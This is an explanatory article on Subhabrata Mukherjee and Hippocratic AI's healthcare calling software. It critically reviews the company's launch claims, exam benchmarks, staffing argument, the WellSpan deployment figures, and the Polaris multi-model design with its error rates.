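# Subhabrata Mukherjee and Hippocratic AI's safety-first language models for healthcare

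## The 2023 launch and Mukherjee's role

Hippocratic AI is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds language models to talk with patients by telephone. Its software reminds people about their medicines, checks on them after a hospital stay and prepares them for procedures, but leaves diagnosis to clinicians. The company announced its plans in May 2023 and promised to put safety first. Subhabrata (Subho) Mukherjee, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft Research, co-founded the company and is its chief science officer. *Polaris* (2024), a paper with Mukherjee as first author, describes the system used for the calls.

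A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces language after training on large amounts of text. That training makes its output fluent but not necessarily true, and LLMs sometimes produce falsehoods that sound completely confident. Developers therefore usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they preferred more likely. The result depends heavily on who rates the answers. For example, a dietician may catch a bad suggestion for a kidney patient that a layperson would reward because it reads well.

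### The launch

On 16 May 2023, Hippocratic AI (2023) announced what it described as the first safety-focused LLM designed for healthcare and a $50 million seed round, an early investment in a new company. The venture capital firms General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Axios called it one of the largest seed investments Andreessen Horowitz had made in a healthcare company.

The idea was then about five months old. In an interview for MedCity News' *Meet the Startup Promising to Deliver the 1st Healthcare-focused Generative AI Model*, chief executive Munjal Shah traced it to a walk in December with Hemant Taneja, the head of General Catalyst. ChatGPT had captivated them both, and they wondered whether such a model could ease the shortage of health workers. They decided early on to avoid diagnosis.

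The company said its mission was to develop "the safest artificial Health General Intelligence". The phrase echoes "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that can match people across most tasks, but the company did not define it in the launch release or give a test for whether it had been reached. In the release for its next funding round, the company dropped the phrase and said its mission was to develop a safety-focused LLM for healthcare (Hippocratic AI, 2024).

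"Safety-first" here means protecting patients from harm caused by wrong or missing advice, such as an overdose that nobody flags. It is unrelated to the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control. The company takes its name from the Hippocratic oath and its motto, "do no harm", from the principle people associate with the oath. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote of a "safety-first ethos" in its own launch statement.

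Before Hippocratic AI, Shah sold Like.com, a shopping site that compared products by their appearance, to Google in 2010. He then started Health IQ, an insurance business that Andreessen Horowitz also backed and that filed for bankruptcy in 2023, according to *Hippocratic AI*, a February 2026 profile by Parikh and Arastu. At launch, the company named one other co-founder, Meenesh Bhimani, an emergency physician and hospital executive who became chief medical officer. Pennic (2023) named the same two co-founders in *Hippocratic AI Launches with $50M for Safety Large Language Model for Healthcare*.

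Accounts differ on how many founders the company had. A launch article that survives as Alliance of CEOs' *Hippocratic AI Raises 50 Million to Power the Healthcare Bot Workforce* mentions Shah "and seven cofounders", eight people in all. Parikh and Arastu list seven: Shah, Bhimani, Mukherjee, Vishal Parikh, Saad Godil, Alex Miller and Kim Parikh.

### Exams, feedback and bedside manner

The company offered three grounds for calling its model safer: exam results, RLHF by health professionals, and a test of bedside manner.

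For the exams it compared the model with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on what it called 114 healthcare certifications and roles. Its own model scored higher on 105. It tied on six and lost on three, as MedCity News reported. The lead was at least five points on 74 of the tests and at least ten on 43, so 31 of the 105 wins came by less than five points. These are some of the scores from the launch release:

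| Test | GPT-4 | Hippocratic AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist licensing exam | 70.9% | 91.1% | 20.2 |
| Registered nurse exam | 76.2% | 88.6% | 12.4 |
| Medical coder exam | 65.3% | 71.0% | 5.7 |
| Hospital safety training quiz | 48.5% | 72.7% | 24.2 |
| Bedside manner: shows empathy | 68.3% | 75.0% | 6.7 |
| Bedside manner: puts the patient at ease | 29.2% | 57.5% | 28.3 |
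| Bedside manner: helps the patient take control | 61.7% | 65.0% | 3.3 |

MedCity News broke the 114 "certifications" down into 106 exams for particular jobs, three published benchmarks and five bedside-manner tests of the company's own. The total therefore includes bedside-manner scores that the company also presented as a separate safety measure. Those five tests barely change the total, but they were not certifications in any ordinary sense. Some of the coverage inflated the claim further. Digital Health Insights' *Hippocratic AI gets $50 million seed funding* (2023) described the model as "equipped with 114 medical certifications", when the company had claimed only to have passed more than 100.

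The ten exams that the company chose to print also make the model look somewhat better than the full results do. The model led on all ten, and by more than ten points on seven. Across the full set, it led by that much on 43 of 114 tests, or 38%. On the best-known exam, the US Medical Licensing Exam, it beat GPT-4 by only 0.43% on text questions, according to the article that Alliance of CEOs reposted. Shah cautioned in the article that developers each run a different subset of that exam, which makes their scores hard to compare.

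Some of the tests were probably short. The company gave no question counts in the release, but the four scores on the hospital safety quiz, which two other commercial models also took, exactly fit a quiz of 33 questions. If that was its length, the 24-point lead amounts to eight answers. One of those two models scored 0.0% on the pharmacist exam. Blind guessing on multiple-choice questions would score higher, so the model may have refused to answer or replied in a form that the graders could not use. The company did not explain the score.

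In the release, the company published a list of exam names and percentages. It named GPT-4 but identified the other two competitors only as "Commercial LLM #1" and "#2". It did not give the size or design of its own model, the source of the questions or the instructions that each model received. Shah declined to name any of the healthcare datasets used in training. That last omission matters most for the exam scores, because practice questions for professional exams circulate widely, and a model trained on a question may recall the answer. Nothing indicates that this happened, but an outsider with only the release could not rule it out or repeat the test. The company referred readers to its website for full results, but by 2026 the same address led to *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, Hippocratic AI's comparison of a much later system with much later rivals.

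Even a perfect exam score would not have shown that the model was fit for the job. Curt Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford with no tie to the company, pointed out that an exam for people presupposes medical school and experience treating patients, neither of which a model has. Shah himself called test-taking "necessary but not sufficient", and the company later emphasized test calls instead.

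RLHF was meant to supply some of what the exams missed. Health professionals would rate the model's responses for their own job, so dieticians, for example, would rank the dietician model's answers. It is unclear how far this had progressed by May 2023. The company wrote in its release that it had already engaged professionals to rate responses, but MedCity News described the feedback as a plan and the recruiting as still under way. Neither account gives the number of raters or ratings.

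David Sontag, an MIT computer scientist who was also unaffiliated with the company, said this kind of training can help a model recognise when it does not know something or should not answer, such as when a patient needs to be told to call 911. This ability seems more directly relevant to patient safety than the exam scores, since an exam mostly rewards answering. The company published no results on it at launch.

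Bedside manner was the most unusual of the three. Bhimani argued that how staff speak to patients affects patients' emotional well-being and the results of their care, and that this applies to billing agents and schedulers as much as to doctors. The company found no existing bedside manner benchmark for language models, so it wrote one and promised to release it. Its model beat GPT-4 on all five measures. The widest gap was on putting patients at ease, where it scored 57.5%, nearly double GPT-4's score. The company evaluated its own model on this benchmark and did not disclose who did the scoring or what conversations they scored.

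The link to safety is also weaker here. A patient who feels at ease may mention a symptom they would otherwise keep to themselves, but may be less inclined to question a wrong dose.

### The sign-off pledge

Shah promised in the release that the company would not launch the model in any role until people already working in that role had judged it "ready and safe". The company was considering roles that included patient navigator, dietician, genetic counsellor, enrolment specialist and medication reminders. Customers would get access to one role at a time and never to the whole model.

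The pledge was the only part of that day's announcement that let outsiders stop a launch. As Shah worded it, the company would keep the dietician model off the market if dieticians refused to approve it, whereas a high exam score did not oblige the company to do anything. Shah did not specify how many professionals had to agree, who would choose them, or what would happen if they were split.

In March 2024 Hippocratic AI described a three-phase test of its software. In the first phase, fewer than 50 physicians and nurses checked that the software covered every critical item for a given kind of call. In the second, more than 1,000 nurses and more than 100 physicians, all with US licences, talked to it while playing patients. The third phase, which began that month, called for 5,000 nurses, 500 physicians and the company's health-system partners. The company wrote that the software would not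 be allowed to speak with patients unsupervised until this phase was complete.

This is much more concrete than Shah's pledge that the people who do each exact job would judge the product. But the clinicians counted in the three phases are all nurses and physicians, even though the same release also offers the product as an answer to shortages of social workers and nutritionists.

### Funding and size since the launch

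Hippocratic AI raised $53 million in March 2024 at a valuation of $500 million. In January 2025 it raised another $141 million at $1.64 billion, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Hippocratic AI raises $141M to staff hospitals with clinical AI agents* (2025). It raised $126 million more in November 2025 at $3.5 billion, for a total of $404 million according to Sacra's *Hippocratic AI*. A 2026 release from the company instead gives the November round as $141 million, perhaps through confusion with the January round, and Simplify's *Hippocratic AI*, a profile on a jobs site, gives the total as $444 million. General Catalyst's *Hippocractic AI* lists between 201 and 1,000 staff. In November 2026, Pennic (2026) reported in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* that the newest system drew on more than 323 million patient conversations.

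### Mukherjee

Mukherjee earned his doctorate in computer science at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, and his dissertation won an award from KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2018. The AI Conference's speaker biography, *Subhabrata Mukherjee*, also lists projects at the research labs of Amazon, IBM and Google. He was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and led work on large models there, including Prometheus and Orca, according to Hippocratic AI's *Bringing Together Generative AI and Healthcare Professionals*.

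Orca, from June 2023, is a method for training a smaller language model on a larger model's answers and the explanations it writes with them. The explanations matter because a model trained only on answers can pick up their style without the reasoning behind them.

Another of his Microsoft papers, *SkipDecode* (Del Corro, Del Giorno and colleagues, 2023), on which Mukherjee was listed last of six authors, presented a way to make LLMs generate text faster. An LLM normally runs every word, or piece of a word, through all of its layers of computation. "Early exit" methods save time by stopping partway when the remaining layers would add little. Earlier versions worked badly when a computer handled many requests in a batch, because it had to wait for the slowest item before it could stop. *SkipDecode* works with batches. In tests on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers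 inside a model, it produced text two to five times faster with negligible loss of quality. Such speed is valuable on the telephone, and Hippocratic AI now considers any model that takes more than three seconds to start speaking too slow for a patient call.

The date of his move to Hippocratic AI is uncertain. The launch release does not mention him, and its list of the founders' former employers includes El Camino Health, Johns Hopkins, Google and Nvidia, but not Microsoft. *SkipDecode*, from July 2023, two months after the launch, gives his affiliation as Microsoft Research, but papers often give the one an author had when doing the work, so he may already have left. By March 2024 he was the first author of the *Polaris* paper. The company's funding release that month again left out Microsoft, though the description of the company on General Catalyst's site includes it. Hippocratic AI,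 Parikh and Arastu, and AI Engineer's *200 Million Patient Interactions Later* all count him as a founder, but none gives a starting date.

Mukherjee leads the development of Hippocratic AI's language, speech and voice models. He has also presented the work publicly, including in an invited talk with Shah at a 2025 workshop on generative AI for health, which NeurIPS lists in the programme as *Munjal Shah & Subho Mukherjee (Hippocratic AI)* (2025). No statement by Mukherjee on AI risks beyond patient safety has been found.

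## Why the company chose non-diagnostic calls, and the staffing argument

Mukherjee's case for automated calls starts from a shortage of health workers. He and his co-authors make this case in the introduction to *Polaris*, and he repeats it in the abstract of a talk, *Building the first Safety-focused Conversational AI for Healthcare*. He probably wrote the abstract after the paper came out in March 2024 and before the company's $141 million funding round in January 2025. The abstract describes Polaris and its tests with nurses, and the conference's page for the talk lists the company's total funding as $120 million, although the page carries the branding of the 2023 event.

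The staffing argument starts from a shortage of health workers in the United States and an ageing population that will need more care. Care teams hold many conversations with patients that involve no diagnosis. If software can hold these safely, clinicians can concentrate on "top-of-license" work, the tasks that need their full qualifications. The authors call this "super-staffing". In the talk abstract, Mukherjee calls generative AI "the key to closing this staffing gap".

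Risk and novelty also favoured routine calls. Mukherjee and his colleagues describe healthcare as a field where errors can be fatal, and they limit Polaris to "low risk non-diagnostic tasks". Other researchers had already built AMIE, a system for diagnostic conversations, but Mukherjee's team saw much less work on everything else that patients and care teams discuss.

The argument works only if routine contact takes up much of clinicians' time, and the paper contains little evidence of that. The closest evidence is a study of physicians in four US states, who spent up to 49% of their time on electronic records and desk work and 33% face to face with patients and staff. Those figures suggest a paperwork problem, which phone calls would only partly solve. According to Parikh and Arastu, Shah had ruled out products for documentation and pre-authorisation letters as "too low a bar".

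### The shortage figures

*Polaris* cites several figures on health care staffing and demand in the United States. One hospital in six expected a critical staffing shortage in 2023, and 28.7% of nurses surveyed that year were considering leaving their jobs. The paper also cites forecasts that the country would be short of more than 4 million health workers by 2026, and that the number of Americans over 65 would rise from 46 million to 64 million by 2030.

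Their best-known figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimated that employers would need to fill over 200,000 nursing posts every year until 2031. Projections of this kind count the posts that nurses leave when they retire or change occupation as well as newly created ones, so the figure does not measure a shortage, though it is easily misread that way. If enough new nurses qualified each year, employers could fill all these posts.

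In his talk, Mukherjee instead cited the World Health Organization's prediction that the world would lack 10 million health workers by 2030. Most of that gap is in poorer countries, but the customers Hippocratic AI names are mainly American hospitals and insurers, along with large drug companies. A product sold to the Cleveland Clinic does little for a district hospital in Malawi. On its website, the company now puts the global shortfall at 15 million.

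### What counts as non-diagnostic

*Polaris* defines its scope by the purpose of a conversation. It excludes conversations that are diagnostic or "directed to clinical decision making", and includes wellness check-ins, reviews of medicines and diet, appointment details and lab results. Lab results fit this scope least easily, because patients usually want to know what a result means.

In one test, a woman with heart failure gives her level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, as 16 and asks if that is normal. Polaris answers that this is a bit higher than the usual range of 11.5 to 15.5. GPT-4 calls the same value normal, even though it quotes an upper limit of 15.5 for women. Polaris's comparison only requires looking up the range for a woman, and the company can reasonably call that non-diagnostic. But Polaris also suggests that medicines or health conditions could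 explain the result, says she should keep a close eye on the level because of her heart failure, and asks whether her health has changed. A nurse who said these things would be starting to interpret the result.

In the Advil example, which is about treatment, a patient with high blood pressure mentions taking Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, for headaches. Polaris warns that it can raise blood pressure, advises the patient to "steer clear of it" and asks about the pain. The software checks the medicine against physician-approved tables of over-the-counter drugs that people with a given condition should avoid, so in a sense a doctor has already made the decision. Such a table cannot account for how well this patient controls their blood pressure, or what they should take instead. GPT-4 asked how often the patient took Advil and at what dose, and the authors faulted it for not mentioning blood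 pressure.

A similar test shows that such questions can have more than one acceptable answer. A patient with heart failure and high blood pressure has started taking Zyrtec-D, an allergy medicine. Polaris advised against it, while GPT-4 advised the patient to monitor their blood pressure more closely. Reviewers scored both replies as correct because both mentioned the effect on blood pressure. But the replies differ on whether to keep taking the medicine, which is what the patient most needs to know, and choosing between them is a small clinical decision.

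Polaris comes closest to diagnosis in an example about the thyroid. A patient who takes levothyroxine, a replacement for thyroid hormone, reports a slightly high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. In Polaris, one model talks to the patient while others supply it with facts. The model for lab results supplied the information that the value was a little high and that levothyroxine can lower it, along with advice to check with a doctor. The model on the call added its own explanation, that the result "might indicate that your thyroid isn't producing enough hormones". A patient already taking the hormone probably knew this, and Polaris did refer the patient to their doctor. Still, it named a likely cause for an abnormal result, which is a large part of diagnosis.

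The company also trains Polaris to make clinical inferences. If a patient says "my shoes do not fit", Polaris is meant to infer that the ankles may be swollen, that the swelling may be retained fluid and that the patient's heart failure may be getting worse. A safe call depends on that inference, because a system that missed it would carry on with its checklist. Polaris therefore does some clinical reasoning, and the "non-diagnostic" label makes more sense as a rule about who acts on it. Polaris can notice a warning sign, but a human clinician decides what is wrong and what to do.

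The company's formal limits match that reading. In January 2026 Hippocratic AI stated that it does not allow anyone to use its agents to prescribe or diagnose. Its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, also rules out hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two. The hospice exclusion may come from experience. According to the description of a 2026 NEJM AI podcast episode, *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, Shah has recounted a hospice-related use in which the technology gave families less emotional support than they needed.

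In July 2025, as part of a US government health technology programme, Hippocratic AI also pledged that its tools would "clearly distinguish educational content from clinical guidance". The Advil reply suggests how hard this is to do in conversation. In one short reply, Polaris told the patient that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, which is education, and to avoid it, which is guidance.

### From check-in calls to "orchestrators"

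The company has greatly expanded its work within those limits. In 2024 it illustrated Polaris with three kinds of outgoing call: follow-up after a hospital stay for heart failure, regular check-ins for chronic kidney disease, and preparation for a colonoscopy. In April 2026 Hippocratic AI (2026) announced AI Front Door, which also takes incoming calls on any topic, and Nurse Co-Pilot, a voice assistant for hospital wards.

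AI Front Door can book appointments, handle billing and coordinate referrals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI rolls out 2 new tools aimed at expanding clinical access*. Hippocratic AI also lists triage among the product's functions. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, which is hard to do without some idea of what might be wrong. Yoo and Larkin (2023) had already imagined a form of "always-on triage" when the company launched publicly, in a16z's launch statement, *Investing in Hippocratic AI*.

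On 13 August 2026 Hippocratic AI (2026) announced "orchestrators", which it described as "Focused on Outcomes, Not Tasks". One of them aims to keep patients from returning to hospital in the 30 days after discharge. The product page, Hippocratic AI's *AI Readmission Reduction*, lists these functions among others:

- grading the severity of symptoms in eight clinical categories, and passing red flags to a nurse during the call
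- finding medicines that a doctor has stopped or changed, or that the patient is taking twice
- "labs and vitals interpretation"
- detecting a cough and classifying it as dry, wet, barking or whooping, to watch for pneumonia, chronic lung disease and heart failure

This is very different from confirming an appointment. The company can still call it non-diagnostic because the software doesn't diagnose or prescribe, and a nurse takes over when it finds a red flag. But the software now strongly influences which patients reach the nurse. If it wrongly grades someone's breathlessness as mild, a clinician may not hear about it until the patient is much worse.

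The return projected on the same page also depends less on outcomes than the talk of them suggests. For a hospital group with $1 billion in patient revenue, the company projects a return of $18.4 million from avoided readmissions and billing for follow-up care. It counts about 300 avoided readmissions at $15,200 each, or about $4.6 million, so roughly three-quarters of the return would come from billing.

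### Price and the fear of replacement

At the launch, Yoo and Larkin asked readers to imagine that phoning patients cost about $0.10 an hour, compared with the $50 or more it might cost at the time. The $0.10 figure was an investor's vision, not a price. It covered only marginal cost, the cost of one more hour of calls once the system exists, and left out the cost of building and testing the system.

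The price most often quoted since 2024 is $9 an hour. Sacra's *Proprietary Healthcare Conversation Models*, an investment research report, gives it as the rate per "agent hour". This rate is 90 times the cost that Yoo and Larkin imagined, but less than a fifth of their figure for a human caller. It is unclear what customers actually pay, because the company negotiates each contract privately and publishes no price on AWS Marketplace. An hourly rate also leaves out the cost of the hospital staff who help write the scripts, review test conversations and take the calls that the software hands over.

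Comparisons like these make the software look like a cheap substitute for nurses. Nurses' unions have objected to AI in patient care partly because they fear that hospitals will use it to cut jobs instead of easing the workload of existing staff. The company replies that its agents add to the workforce. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) write of "augmenting rather than replacing human clinicians". Shah refuses to call an AI agent a nurse, according to NEJM AI.

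Shah's refusal matters for honesty with patients, who might trust a "nurse" more than they would trust software. But the software may still take over nurses' work. In *Polaris*, the company set out to automate tasks "typically performed by nurses", among others, and asked its testers whether the AI was as effective as a nurse. The company has been more direct about call-centre staff, announcing in April 2026 that AI Front Door "replaces fragmented call centers".

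The company now also argues that many of its calls would never have happened otherwise. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* tells hospitals that follow-ups and screening reminders "fall through the cracks when staff are stretched". Hippocratic AI (2026) presents this as a move from scarcity to abundance in a July paper, where Shah describes "an infinite supply at a very low cost".

This is a better reply to the unions than the original argument, because the calls don't replace work that anyone was doing. It also weakens the claim that they free up clinicians' time. A call that no nurse would have made saves nurses no time, and it creates work if the patient turns out to need a nurse. The benefit would then have to come from better care, such as catching a problem early, and showing that requires different evidence from a count of hours saved.

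### The WellSpan deployment

The most detailed staffing figures come from WellSpan Health, a health system in southern Pennsylvania and northern Maryland. Mukherjee and colleagues report that its AI agent, "Ana", held nearly 2 million conversations with patients from September 2024 to September 2025. They take the figures from a manuscript submitted to NEJM Catalyst. At least two of the manuscript's six authors, Meenesh Bhimani and Jonathan Agnew, are from Hippocratic AI.

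The largest effect was in WellSpan's primary care call centres. Because of staff shortages, these had served only half of the practices, and callers waited a long time. With the agent, the centres served every practice. The agent first answered simple questions about opening hours, directions and parking, then began booking appointments, and eventually handled more than half of those made by phone. Fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it.

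The agent spent an average of 850 hours a week talking, which the authors equate to the work of 28 full-time call-centre specialists. That implies about 30 hours of talk per specialist each week, which is plausible for full-time staff. The authors compare the call centres before and after the change, with no comparison group, so anything else WellSpan changed in those 13 months could have contributed. Even so, going from half of practices to all of them is a large improvement, and the agent probably contributed substantially to it.

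But the people whose workload fell were mostly doing call-centre work, such as answering routine questions and booking appointments, and the authors give no figure for nursing or physician hours saved. The deployment therefore supports the claim that the software can make up for missing administrative staff. It does not show that nurses and doctors spend the time they gain on work that only they can do, which "super-staffing" depends on. The company's most direct claim about nurses' time is for the newer Nurse Co-Pilot, which Hippocratic AI says gives each nurse back nearly four hours per shift, or about a third of a 12-hour shift.

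WellSpan also used the agent for calls closer to those in the 2024 paper, and most patients did not complete them. The agent tried to call 11,000 women to tell them their mammograms were normal. It reached 5,019 (45.6%) and completed the conversation with 2,734, or 24.9% of the total. In a colonoscopy programme, 1,627 patients had agreed to receive coaching calls, but only 30.8% completed full conversations.

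The software may not be at fault for the low completion rate, since people ignore calls from human staff too. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many patients WellSpan's own staff would have reached. But low completion limits the savings, because the hospital still needs another way to inform the other three-quarters of the mammogram patients. A missed call matters less when the result is normal than when it is abnormal.

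Colonoscopy patients gave the agent an average of 8.65 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, but only 460 of the 1,627 gave a rating. Patients who hung up early or never answered probably had little chance to give a low score, so the average may overstate satisfaction.

The mammogram figures are not quite consistent. The paper reports an average conversation of 3.3 minutes and a total of more than 350 hours of "direct patient engagement". At that length, 5,019 conversations would take about 276 hours. The total could still be right if many patients had more than one conversation, but the paper doesn't report this.

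WellSpan was evidently satisfied. In July 2026 it expanded its work with the company into a multi-year partnership covering inpatient and outpatient care, as Pennic (2026) reported in *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership*. As a co-developer, WellSpan now has a stake in the product's success, which makes it a less independent source. But the move into hospital wards also gives it a chance to measure how many hours of nursing time the software saves and what nurses do with them, which the call centres could not show.

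## How Polaris is meant to prevent errors

In Polaris, a primary model talks with the patient, and specialist models do narrow jobs, such as checking drug doses or lab values. Hippocratic AI calls the group a constellation. In the first version, which Mukherjee's team described in *Polaris*, the primary model had 70 to 100 billion parameters and the whole group had more than a trillion.

### One turn of a conversation

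A turn starts when the patient stops speaking and speech recognition software converts the audio to text. Polaris then produces its reply in five steps:

1. Ordinary program code writes a separate prompt for each specialist. The prompt draws on the conversation so far and on a shared "state", which records things like the checklist items still to cover.
2. The specialists process their prompts at the same time. They return fixed fields instead of free text. The dose checker, for example, returns "correct", "high" or "low".
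3. The code uses these results to update the state and to write short tasks, such as telling the patient the right dose.
4. The code puts the conversation, the new state and the tasks into the primary model's prompt.
5. The primary model writes the reply, and speech software reads it aloud.

If the patient starts talking again, the system starts over with the longer statement. It also deletes old tasks so that they don't clutter the prompt.

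The specialists finish before the primary model writes its reply, and the procedure has no step for checking that reply, so the primary model could add its own explanation of the thyroid result to the facts it received. Polaris 4, from 2025, checks some drafts. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, when Polaris 4 quotes an insurer's policy, another model compares the draft with the source text and has the draft revised if the source doesn't support it.

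Checks can be synchronous or asynchronous. A synchronous check delays the reply until it finishes, which makes sense when the primary model needs a fact before it can answer. An asynchronous check runs in the background without delaying the reply, but its result reaches the primary model in a later turn, so the patient may already have heard a mistake.

The 2024 work focused on synchronous checks. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* (2025) added slower "deep thinking" models that triple-check labs, medications and escalations. By 2026 some background checks could pause the system before a sensitive action. Others run after the call, when staff can still phone a patient back to correct a wrongly booked appointment, but this helps less if the patient has just taken the wrong dose.

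One safeguard relies more on program code than on a model's judgement. The code keeps the medical record out of the primary model's prompt until the person on the phone has confirmed their name and date of birth, so the model has nothing private to reveal before then.

### Escalation and the doxylamine case

Three specialist models decide whether a call needs a human clinician. The first checks for symptoms at every turn of the conversation. It has to distinguish a patient whose neck hurts from one whose job is "a pain in the neck". If it finds a symptom, the system adds a set of follow-up questions to the primary model's prompt, and a second model tracks whether the patient has answered them. The third model decides whether to transfer the call. The company trained all three on calls in which nurses played patients and labelled the right decision.

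The symptom may come up in a call about something else. In *Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough*, Vishal Parikh (2026), a co-founder and the company's chief product officer, describes a patient who asked for a neurology appointment after being struck by lightning. He points out that software that only booked the appointment would have failed badly.

An overdose can also trigger an escalation. In one test, a patient reports taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an antihistamine used for allergies and sleep. One of the medication specialist's two models picks out the drug's name, and the other compares the dose with the limit on the drug label or in one of the physician-approved tables. The limit here is 75 mg a day, so the system activates the escalation specialist. The primary model tells the patient that the dose is above the recommended daily amount and asks them to stay on the line for a nurse.

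GPT-4 described the same drug as "generally safe", suggested that the patient mention it to their doctor, and then moved on to blood sugar.

The check still depends on using the right limit. Hippocratic AI's later benchmark includes a patient who takes 100 mg of diphenhydramine, a similar drug. That is twice the maximum for a single dose but well below the daily maximum of 300 mg, so a system that checked only the daily total would miss it.

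### Why use several models?

Mukherjee and his co-authors give four main reasons:

- **Redundancy.** If the primary model misses a problem, a specialist may still catch it.
- **Specialisation.** The primary model has to keep track of a long conversation, much of which is irrelevant to a dose calculation. The authors argue that models reason better with short, targeted instructions.
- **Separate updating.** Engineers can add a new drug or hospital policy without retraining the whole system.
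- **Speed.** The models run at the same time, and some run only when the conversation calls for them.

Hippocratic AI's *Voice, Safety, and Latency* puts the longest acceptable wait on a call at about 1.5 seconds. A language model alone can take 0.2 to 2 seconds, and speech recognition and a synthetic voice add more time.

Parikh also argues that errors accumulate, so a model that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time will get all ten right less than 82% of the time. That is correct if the errors are independent, but dividing the steps among ten models does not change the result unless each model is also much more accurate. To get all ten steps right 99% of the time, each would need to be right about 99.9% of the time. The company's early experience does suggest that one model was not enough. Its single-model prototypes stalled at around 80% accuracy on clinical questions, according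 to Jhaveri in *Voice, Safety, and Latency*.

### What the design costs

*Polaris* concedes three problems. The first is false alarms, which fill the primary model's prompt with irrelevant tasks and can send nurses unnecessary calls. The system seems to have improved here. The share of calls it escalated fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% that August. Mukherjee and colleagues report that escalation errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which suggests that the system didn't escalate fewer calls by missing more emergencies.

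Specialists can also give conflicting instructions. In one simulated call, a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blames it on miso soup. The lab specialist supplies the normal range and marks both numbers as high. The escalation specialist instructs the primary model to say that it has noted the problem and will inform the care team. The primary model puts the escalation task first. It says that salty soup can raise blood pressure and that it will pass on the reading, but it never gives the normal range. That priority is reasonable, although the patient could conclude that the soup fully explains the high reading.

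The third drawback is that tuning is harder. Because the specialists change the primary model's prompt at every turn, the company has to train on each turn separately instead of on whole calls, which takes more computing. The models can also deadlock, for example when the primary model treats a discussion of diet as finished but the checklist specialist does not. The developers solved this by having the primary model control when to move on, while the specialist only keeps the record. This makes the conversation smoother but removes one of the checks.

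Running so many models is also expensive. Parikh estimates that 30 or more queries to frontier models would cost over $100 per hour of conversation, more than ten times the $9 an hour often quoted as the company's price. The company therefore trains its own models, starting from open-source ones.

### From one trillion to 7.4 trillion parameters

The company has kept the basic design and made it much larger:

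| Version | Total parameters | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (March 2024) | Over 1 trillion | Primary model of 70–100 billion |
| Polaris 2.0 | Over 3 trillion | Primary model six times larger; over 20 support models |
| Polaris 3.0 (March 2025) | 4.2 trillion | 22 models; "deep thinking" checks |
| Polaris 4 (November 2025) | 4.1 trillion | Primary model of 300 billion; in-house speech recognition |
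| Polaris 5.0 (2026) | Over 5 trillion | Primary model of 700 billion |
| Polaris 6 Ultra (November 2026) | 7.4 trillion | Primary model of 671 billion; 30 supervisor models |

In *Polaris 2.0*, Mukherjee reported that the larger system responded about as quickly as the first. To make the primary model smaller for Polaris 4, the company removed layers from Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and retrained what was left. In *Polaris 4*, Mukherjee (2025) describes the result as "right sized" for voice calls. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* reports that the next version cut the wait before the first sound from 2.1 to 1.5 seconds, despite being larger.

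The number of specialists has barely changed since Polaris 4, so the recent growth has come from larger models. Polaris 6 Ultra also has 142 monitors that track the system while it is in use, according to Pennic.

### Testing the redundancy argument

Mukherjee and colleagues give error rates for Polaris 4 with and without its specialists, and for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The last column below is the constellation's rate divided by the primary model's.

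| Task | GPT-4o | Primary model alone | Constellation | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% | 1 in 310 |
| Labs and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 1 in 150 |
| Escalation | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% | 1 in 106 |
| Clarifying unclear speech | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 1 in 4 |
| Recognising medical speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% | All |

If the checks add no errors of their own, they miss about one medication error in 310. Three independent checks could in principle achieve this if each missed one error in seven, because together they would miss about one in 340.

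But the checks are unlikely to be fully independent. The models work from the same transcript and patient record, and may share training data and underlying open-source models. If 1% of the primary model's errors had a cause that also made every check fail, at least one in 100 would get through. A rate of one in 310 is possible only if such shared causes account for no more than about 0.3% of the primary model's medication errors.

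Parikh's account suggests that models often fail together. The company tried asking a model the general question of whether the system had made a mistake, but Parikh says this "does not work" because the judge faces the same problem and so has the same error rate. An equally error-prone judge would still be very useful if it made different mistakes. If each model had an independent error rate of 3.1%, both would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Parikh's remedy is to give the judge a narrower question or use a slower, more capable model. The specialists should therefore do better than a general judge, since they handle narrower questions such as whether a dose matches a table.

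It is unclear how much Polaris's checks help. The most direct test of a single check comes from scheduling. Polaris wrongly told patients that it had booked an appointment in 0.49% of the interactions reviewed. A check during the call cut this to 0.13%, so it missed about one error in four. Later checks caught the rest, but only after the patient had heard the wrong information.

The calculation is also valid only if the error rates come from comparable calls. The paper describes the clinical error rates as coming from audits of live calls, but it does not explain how the primary model or GPT-4o alone was tested on such calls, or how many cases were reviewed. If the primary model faced a medication question in every test, but only one in ten of the constellation's calls included one, the constellation's error rate on medication questions would be 0.1%, and the checks would miss one error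 in 31.

Polaris 4 escalated 0.77% of calls in August 2025. If its 0.07% error rate covers all calls, it made one escalation error for every 11 calls it escalated. Assuming that its escalations were mostly right, a system that never escalated a call would have an error rate of only about 0.8%.

Hippocratic AI reports that Polaris detected the correct escalation 99.75% of the time on a later set of 3,400 transcripts. The 0.25% error rate is more than three times the earlier figure, even though the system was newer. The most likely explanation is that the later test contained harder cases.

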